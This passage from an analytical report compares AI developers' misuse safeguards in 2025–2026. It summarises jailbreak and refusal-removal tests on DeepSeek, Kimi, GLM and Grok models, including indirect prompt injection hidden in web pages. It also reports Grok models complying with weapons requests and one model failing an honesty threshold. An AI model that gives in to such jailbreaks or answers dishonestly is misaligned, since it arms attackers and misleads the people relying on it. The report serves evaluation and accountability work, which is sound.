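FAR.AI filled part of that gap ten days later. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek V4 Pro requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks, which they estimated would take about 15, 45 and 150 minutes to prepare. The attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

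V4 Pro's refusals of direct requests show that DeepSeek had trained it to recognize dangerous subjects, but someone could get around that training with modest effort. A tester who used only direct requests would have given the model a perfect score.

The 15-minute attack used a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model. It worked on V4 Pro without any changes. Struppek and colleagues connect this to the risks of open weights, since a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But the team ran its tests through DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against a public jailbreak, or added a filter to its servers at any time. For users of that service, at least, the weakness had little to do with the release of the weights.

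Two months later, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or conduct offensive operations.

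One test simulated an attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model its initial access, so a real company would usually be a harder target. The American models in the comparison got further, but the institutes ran them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed this kind of work, but not how they compare with those on Claude or GPT.

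How much a model should refuse here is also debatable, because security teams write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. A developer might reasonably allow this for customers it has vetted, but it cannot vet the people who download a model's weights.

### Differences between open-weight models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best public evidence that open-weight models differ in how easy they are to misuse, which would mean that releasing the weights doesn't explain everything. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments and that METR listed among the signatories without a framework. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as they would run for someone who downloaded them, and tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

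CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It asked them directly, then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Its protection was patchier elsewhere:

- On ten tasks that involved developing an exploit over many steps, without an openly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused.
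- On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

The comparison among the Chinese models is the most useful one for understanding incentives. None of them had added filters, so the release of the weights can't explain why GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than the others. Z.ai must have trained its model differently. The comparison with the American models is harder to interpret because their developers have concentrated their classifiers on biology, and CAISI left those classifiers on.

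CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model only with prompts and did not remove its refusal training.

Z.ai went further with its next version. The release page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. In August 2026, the company postponed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to security partners it had vetted. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

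The delay doesn't seem to have been enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think the Chinese company is reckless. They also compared an open-weight model with hosted ones, so part of the difference would exist however hard Z.ai had tried. But their result isn't surprising if Gleave is right that reasonably robust safeguards take about a year to build.

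### What developers tested before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what attackers could do with the model after removing its refusals and training it further, which refusal rates don't measure.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI investigated whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. It also investigated whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

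*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss further using OpenAI's own best methods. Training one version not to refuse cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cyberattacks.

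On one long-answer biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this capability.

Even so, the retrained model didn't seem much more capable than models already available. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on the other internal biology tests. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged roughly 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than o3 on cyberattacks. OpenAI had classed o3 as below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below High too.

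The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model this extra training, so an attacker who put the same effort into R1 or Kimi K2 might have narrowed the gap. More seriously, the test's upper bound applies only to August 2025, and attackers can keep applying better training methods and tools to the same weights for years. OpenAI also designed the test, ran most of it and judged the result.

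The experiment offers some evidence on whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect of these cuts, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. With refusals trained out of both models, they scored about the same on biology. Halving some datasets is a mild intervention, though, and removing far more might produce a different result.

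DeepSeek also assessed R1's safety in a report included with the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and about equal to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is roughly consistent with Cisco's results. It rated R1 more highly when its own risk-control system screened the conversations, and it acknowledged that further training could undermine the model's protections. By the time the paper appeared, the weights had been public for about eight months, and most people who had downloaded them were presumably running R1 without the risk-control system.

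Other open-weight developers have made weaker public commitments to test for misuse, or none. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. In METR's December 2025 count, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, the French developer of Large 4, had no frontier safety framework, but Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, did. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news article about Chinese AI, that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of the 857 were probably minor models that didn't need one.

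### What follows from releasing the weights

Attackers can also remove refusal training from some hosted models. In early 2025, Murphy and colleagues did this to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the fine-tuning that their developers offered customers. Before fine-tuning, those three models and the small version of R1 refused nearly every harmful request. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% on a measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were.

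Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the three hosted models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could add such a filter the following week, but DeepSeek had no way to add one to other people's copies of R1.

Attackers' ability to strip out refusals limits what refusal training can achieve in an open-weight model. Suppose it costs an attacker $100 to find a jailbreak and $500 to strip out the refusals. The attacker will choose the jailbreak. If the developer improves its training until a jailbreak costs $10,000, the attacker will strip out the refusals instead, so the hundredfold improvement raises the cost of misuse only fivefold. Once somebody shares the stripped version, everybody else can download it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

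An open-weight developer therefore gets less protection for its money than a hosted one, so spending less on refusals would make some sense. The table separates the weaknesses that come with releasing the weights from other weaknesses.

| Weakness | Does it follow from releasing the weights? | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Users can remove the model's refusals | Yes | Leave dangerous material out of training, as far as that works |
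| Downloaded copies run without the developer's filters | Yes | Supply a filter for honest users, who may want one |
| A known jailbreak keeps working on old copies | Yes | Train the next model to resist it |
| A known jailbreak works on the developer's own service | No | Add or update a filter there |
| The model gives in to common jailbreaks from the start | No | Improve refusal training |
| Nobody outside knows what the model can do without refusals | No | Test a retrained version before release and publish the results |

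DeepSeek's models have had several avoidable weaknesses. A common jailbreak worked on R1-0528, and a public one still worked on V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If that is roughly right, DeepSeek could have shipped a more resistant R1.

Large models need expensive hardware, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on specialized data-centre chips. A novice without such equipment would find it much easier to pay DeepSeek by the query, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service would hinder the attackers who most need help. But CAISI notes that other companies also host DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, and the novice can switch to one of them unless they add filters too.

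The decision to publish the weights can matter more than everything else in the table. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's power matters most, and that a weak model is "not concerning either way". On that view, OpenAI could responsibly release gpt-oss even though its refusals were easy to remove, because the retrained version stayed below the company's threshold. If a stronger model exceeded its developer's threshold in the same test, better refusal training would not fix the problem. The developer would have to withhold the weights or accept that attackers would have the model without safeguards.

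## Whether capability explains the differences

The idea that protection follows capability combines two claims. The first is that a smarter model should be harder to trick, which would mean that the gap between developers will shrink by itself as the weaker models improve. The second is that a developer should spend more on protecting a more dangerous model. If that is true, a lagging developer has an excuse for thin safeguards, but only while its model is less dangerous than the leaders' models were when they strengthened their safeguards.

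### Smarter models and resistance to attack

The main evidence on the first claim comes from a public contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a joint paper by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, at least two of which had not been in the contest.

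The UK AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and found an R² of 0.097. R² measures how much one quantity helps to predict another:

**R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from the science score ÷ squared errors when always guessing the average)**

The science score accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Predictions based on the score would typically be off by only about 5% less than guessing the average for every model. Davies notes that more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the effect was small next to the fortyfold difference between the two systems that his team timed.

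The 10% figure is imprecise. If the institute plotted all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to about 45%. Models from the same developer also share weaknesses, so the sample is effectively smaller than 19. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. A model can answer chemistry questions well and still be bad at detecting attempts to manipulate it.

The attacks also had little to do with weapons. Some were meant to make an AI agent reveal another patient's medical records. Other attacks were hidden in material that the agent read, such as web pages, and the victim of this kind is usually the user. Hidden attacks worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

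Comparisons between models from the same company are more persuasive than the overall figure. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks worked on them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness didn't improve by a similar amount. Greater capability can also help an attacker, who may be able to converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow.

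Davies also compared attacks on a single model. His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Because the model was the same, its capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to companies' investment in safeguards against a few kinds of request. Across the latest models from different providers, the time needed for a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

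The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on "effort and resource" and on which systems each company chooses to give its best defences. Its staff are well placed to judge because they have worked with several developers on their safeguards, but they support the conclusion with test results, not figures on spending.

The contest is much weaker evidence on whether companies with more dangerous models invest more in safeguards. It ended a month before Anthropic first gave a model ASL-3 protection, and a filter for weapons questions wouldn't have stopped an agent from leaking medical records. Testing this claim requires equally capable models from a later date.

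### Grok 4.5 and models of its class

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* quotes Elon Musk calling it "an Opus-class model". Opus had until recently been Anthropic's best model family. SpaceXAI did not claim to match its rivals' largest new models, so Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are fairer comparisons than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), and the last row comes from FAR.AI's tests.

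| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known security flaws (CyberGym), safeguards off | 80.4% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Fixing hard software problems (SWE-Bench Pro) | 64.7% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Professional office work (GDPval-AA v2 rating) | 1535 | 1600 | 1493 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | In four of five domains | None | None |

SpaceXAI chose which tests to report and took some of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own documents, so small differences mean little. But the three models clearly scored in the same range, and Grok scored higher than the other two on the one test of offensive cyber ability. If capability determined how strong safeguards were, Grok's cyber safeguards should have been about as strong as those of the other two.

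In the first version of the card, SpaceXAI gave Opus 4.8 a CyberGym score of 0.0% because the model had refused every task. Six days later, SpaceXAI replaced this with 78.1%, the model's score without its safeguards. Opus could therefore do almost everything that Grok could do in this test. With its safeguards on, it might also have refused to help a security team that had a good reason to reproduce a known flaw.

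Grok's biology scores are high too. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an outside tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. SpaceXAI reports 65.5% for Grok 4.5 with its safeguards off. The testers may have used different settings, but Grok's score is about 50% higher than o3's, and OpenAI already considered its models of that period close to the "High" threshold in biology.

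SpaceXAI describes Grok's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and expects it to give limited help to "an already-trained actor". It doesn't state the threshold, though xAI's early 2025 draft framework gave 15% as an example for the same test. The choice of a trained attacker is also strange, because Anthropic and OpenAI base their triggers on novices, who have much more to gain from a model that outperforms experts.

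Grok's knowledge doesn't explain where its safeguards are weak either. It scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in biology (90.9%) and chemistry (87.3%), but FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in chemistry and none in biology.

Grok did better in SpaceXAI's own tests, answering only 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack. But an average like this can be low even if a few attacks work nearly every time, and an attacker would reuse those few.

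SpaceXAI seems to have chosen lighter safeguards partly as a selling point. It advertises them as "non-intrusive" and promises never to silently pass a request to a weaker model, which is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's approach with Fable 5. A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain the choice, since Axios reports that SpaceXAI was leasing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Grok's protection in biology may have improved soon afterwards. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that LatchBio independently tested Grok 4.6 and found it the best model at refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work. This is the company's summary of an outside test, and biology was already Grok's best-defended subject. Still, it shows that a company can have a leading result on one kind of protection without having the most capable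 model.

### The same pattern among other developers

Security scores varied widely in 2025 as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports results for six developers' models, on a scale where 1 is the best score. All six scored at least 0.92 on a set of simple safety tests, but they differed much more on HarmBench, the collection Cisco used against DeepSeek R1.

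| Model | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 scored below R1, an older model, on HarmBench, although xAI had said that its strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The benchmark includes many lesser harms, such as misinformation, so the ranking might be different for weapons alone.

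The security company F5 Labs (2026) found that the latest flagship models had average capability scores between about 38% and 53% in July 2026. Their scores on its security index ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but only 46.58 on security. The index covers much more than catastrophic misuse, but such a narrow range in capability is unlikely to explain much of the wide range in security.

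### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google is one of the richest AI developers and could easily afford better filters, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation for Gemini's weaknesses.

Google has published little that would settle whether capability explains the differences. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, reports that the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning, but not the critical level, and that Google kept its mitigations active. Mowshowitz observed in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the model reached several alert thresholds, all already reached by its predecessor, and that Google gave few details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluating content safety.

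Google DeepMind (2025) describes a standard approach that includes applying mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. This weakens any argument from Google that a model below that level doesn't need the strongest safeguards. Gemini's safeguards also covered the requests in FAR.AI's test, but they often failed under attack.

Independent evidence on Gemini's dangerous abilities is limited. SecureBio, which tracks biology scores for models from nine companies, reports that frontier models have surpassed human experts. A flagship Gemini model therefore probably knows enough biology to matter, but these scores don't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

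Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, argues that the capability of Gemini 3 Pro had outpaced its moderation. He asked three models 73 harmless science questions and counted the numerical details in their answers. Gemini gave the most on 78% of the questions. He also asked another 11 questions that hinted at bad intent. By his notes, Gemini failed on eight of these, and Claude and ChatGPT failed on two each.

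Richter's measure of capability works poorly for this purpose, because a model with looser filters will give more detail even if it knows no more than its rivals. He also examined biological weapons in depth only with Gemini, so he couldn't show that the others would have done better there. His results suggest at most that Gemini's filters were looser, and don't establish that Gemini was as dangerous as the better-protected models.

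### DeepSeek's eight-month lag

DeepSeek has a better claim to the capability excuse. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a model from exam research, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between a model's ability and the task's difficulty:

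**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from all the results, and scored ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore about 12 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

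DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI, which found a larger lag, has a political interest in showing that Chinese models are behind, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some with unpublished questions. A less capable model needs less protection, so DeepSeek's weak safeguards are harder to excuse if its own figures are right.

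Even with the larger lag, V4 Pro had reached the general capability level at which the leaders acted. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI made its first "High" decision in July, a month before GPT-5. If DeepSeek had done the same at that level, V4 Pro would have launched with comparable protection, at least on DeepSeek's own servers. The model had been trained to refuse direct requests, but in May 2026 FAR.AI got past its refusals on those servers with an old public jailbreak. DeepSeek's safeguards were then at least a year behind Anthropic's, while its general capability was about eight months behind.

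But an average over five areas can mislead about particular weapons. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on two science tests, with 90% against 91% on GPQA and 74% against 72% on the other. On difficult cyber tasks, it scored an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Opus and 71% for GPT-5.5. Lower capability is therefore a weaker excuse for DeepSeek in biology and chemistry than in cyberattacks, though neither science test measures how much a model could help with a weapon.

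Lower capability was a better excuse for weaker safeguards in 2025. If DeepSeek was eight months behind, its models from that summer would have matched American models from late 2024, when all of Anthropic's models still ran under ASL-2. Amodei also had not considered DeepSeek's early models dangerous.

Research from China made that position harder to defend. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025, assessed 18 models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528. It tested how much the models knew about hazardous biology and chemistry and how readily they refused to share it. Both matter because a model that knows little can safely answer more questions, and the most worrying models are those that know a lot and seldom refuse.

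The laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 models belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, which calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so several of the models it could not rule out must have been open-weight. The laboratory cautioned that it would need more detailed study to reach a firmer conclusion. But Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards that summer because they couldn't rule out danger either.

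It is less clear whether capability explains Moonshot's safeguards. CAISI considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by April 2026, so the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was further behind. Kimi K3 was stronger, and in a July test its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It still did worse than the American models in that test, and the American developers had introduced their heaviest cyber protections fairly recently. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer biology questions than GLM-5.2, but this difference doesn't show how dangerous its answers were.

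These lags also limit what the leaders' safeguards can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a given capability becomes cheaper to develop over time, so strong safeguards on the best models mainly delay its spread and give society time to prepare. If a developer eight months behind adds no effective safeguards, that delay lasts about eight months.

### When lower capability is a good excuse

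The table gives a rough judgement for each developer, based on what was known about its models at the time.

| Developer and period | How well lower capability excuses weak safeguards |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Fairly well, though outside testers could not rule out danger |
| DeepSeek, from April 2026 | Poorly in biology, somewhat better for cyberattacks |
| Moonshot, mid-2026 | Partly for cyberattacks; unclear for biology |
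| xAI, August 2025 | Well for cyberattacks, where it rated its models below a professional; poorly in biology |
| SpaceXAI, July 2026 | Very poorly for cyberattacks and probably poorly in chemistry |
| Google, mid-2026 | Unclear, because it has published few details |

The best evidence for the capability view is in biology, the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four flagship models. The graders' errors make that result less certain, but companies do seem to guard against misuse in the domain they have admitted is dangerous.

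Most of the difference between the four developers is in the other domains, where capability explains much less of it. In chemistry, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI did little direct testing of the danger in 2025, but their later models resisted FAR.AI's attacks, while Grok and Gemini did not.

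## Grok's safety documents and the effect of public criticism

Even if capability doesn't explain why Grok is easier to misuse than its strongest rivals, outside pressure might be slowly closing the gap. xAI is a good test of this because researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, and it has since released enough models to show whether the criticism had a lasting effect.

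xAI was already late with its framework. It published the draft on 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, by 102 days and published the final framework on 20 August. Its previous flagship, Grok 3, had come out in February without a model card.

### The criticism of Grok 4

Elon Musk unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in a livestream about its benchmark scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no safety results with the model. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had not answered questions about whether a model card existed or would be released.

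Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said that without a card it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but said "it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with their own safety reporting, but said they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings.

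Both men work for competitors of xAI, but anyone could easily check whether xAI had published the document, and nobody at xAI claimed it had. Marks also said that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, which he was in no position to know. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that later called Anthropic unsafe. He gave no test results, so outsiders could not check his claim or Marks's.

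American legislators seem to have been quieter, and no member of Congress appears to have published a letter asking xAI for the missing card. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in early 2026, but it concerned non-consensual sexual images made with Grok, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

### What the first outside tests found

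The most detailed early test came from an anonymous newcomer to LessWrong, who tried Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July. *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) reports that Grok complied with requests about chemical and nuclear weapons, plague bacteria, illegal drugs, terrorist propaganda and suicide, although the tester used no sophisticated jailbreaks. In some cases, Grok answered even after describing the request as dangerous and illegal in its visible reasoning.

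The test shows that some very serious requests got through in the first two days, but not how often this happened. The tester gave only one or two examples per subject, did not count refusals, and did not ask other developers' models the same questions. No specialist checked whether the instructions would work, and the tester thought the nuclear answer was not very actionable. The tester also expected that nothing would stop Grok from helping with advanced biological weapons, but had not tested this.

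Microsoft reached a similar conclusion more formally. *Grok 4*, a page in its AI model catalogue, warns customers that Microsoft's own evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it offers in the same way. Grok was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on safety and jailbreak tests. The page gives no figures and doesn't single out weapons. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, but it also earns money when customers use Grok, so it had some reason not to discourage them.

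xAI changed its safeguards within days. By 15 July, the anonymous tester had noticed new filters that blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm requests, although they did not stop the methods described in the post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety team on 16 July and saw no further changes. Barak posted his criticism on 15 July as well, so it probably wasn't what prompted the filters. Public examples of dangerous answers are a likelier cause.

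Readers of the post disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that refusals have almost no bearing on whether AI will threaten humanity's existence, and that "Ignoring safety theater is not negligence." That may be right about AI systems escaping human control, but refusals matter more when the danger is a person who wants help with a weapon. Another commenter pointed out that xAI later said it relied on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse, not on Grok 4 lacking the knowledge. If those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at something it was trying to do.

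### The card of 20 August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. In it, xAI named Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as its area of highest concern. For six weeks, then, anyone could use a model whose biological knowledge worried its own developer, and outsiders couldn't read what the developer had found or what it had done about it.

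The card was fairly informative. xAI admitted that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", and said all its products now had filters against biological and chemical weapons. It also disclosed that it had not evaluated Grok's radiological or nuclear capabilities, because it expected controls on information and materials to keep that risk low.

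But xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", meaning Grok 4 as it was in August, after at least one round of new filters. The results therefore don't show how well protected the model was on 9 July. They also don't settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks, because xAI didn't say when it ran the tests.

xAI also mislabelled some of the results. It wrote that it had translated its harmful requests into several languages, including Spanish and Arabic. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published 89 days later, it disclosed that a mistake in the settings had limited the tests in its earlier cards to English. xAI apparently found the error itself while preparing the new card, which is a small reason to make developers publish the same tests repeatedly.

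### The record since Grok 4

The table gives the date printed on the first version of each card. A company may post a card online after that date, so the actual delays could be longer.

| Model | Launch | Model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
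| Grok 4.20 | Probably February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | Probably several weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

xAI was punctual for the rest of 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, and the Grok 4.1 card did the same, so each new document needed less work than the first.

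Grok 4.20's release is harder to date. xAI seems to have opened a beta version to the public in mid-February 2026, which would make the card about seven weeks late. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the model as already available in xAI's web and phone apps, but that wording alone doesn't prove a delay, because xAI described Grok 4.1 in almost the same way on its launch day. Grok 4.3 is missing from the table because the date of its card is unclear. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* gives a release date of 27 May 2026, but that is for Google's own platform.

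The gap for Grok 4.5 is better documented. Axios reported the launch on 8 July 2026, and the newsletter article *Model Drop* noted two days later that the model had no card, although xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1. Reports that Grok 4.5 launched without a card were correct, but xAI dated the first version of the card 14 July and revised it on 20 July.

Sources disagree on whether Grok 4.6 launched with a model card. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) stated on 13 August that the model had come out without one. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the same day that SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the launch. The company may have posted the card some hours after releasing the model. Forkast's articles also appear to be machine-written, so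 the company's date is probably more reliable.

Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports the company's claim that the model set records on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and cybersecurity requests, but doesn't mention a card.

The content of the cards changed too. The Grok 4 card was mostly about safety. xAI wrote that the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card was to describe the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful, and it put coding and office work first. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to red-team, with a focus on catastrophic risk, but the first Grok 4.5 card describes no outside safety testing and does not mention xAI's own framework.

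The later cards also look hurried. In the revised Grok 4.5 card, the scores xAI reported for Grok and Claude Opus 4.8 on a web-research test are identical to their scores on an unrelated database test, which looks like a copying mistake. SpaceXAI corrected Grok 4.6's results for cyber misuse, self-harm and honesty five days after the model came out, when customers were already using it.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the broken framework

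xAI broke its final framework almost as soon as it had published it. In late August 2025 the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programmers, and The Information reported a month later that this had violated the policy's terms. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, had found the violation. He accused xAI of "violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly".

xAI's framework limits how often a model may answer restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also requires the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 appears to have failed the MASK requirement. Because that requirement concerns honesty, the apparent failure is weak evidence about protection against weapons, but stronger evidence about how binding xAI considered its limits.

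xAI reported dishonesty rates of 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4.1, released that November, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The company kept its limit at 50%, and the rate fell to 27% with Grok 4.20.

Stein-Perlman could catch the violation because xAI had published both a limit and a result. Before August 2025, xAI had not published a final framework or any model cards, so nobody could have made the same comparison. Publishing these documents exposed xAI to a kind of criticism it had previously avoided.

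### Google's late report and OpenAI's missing one

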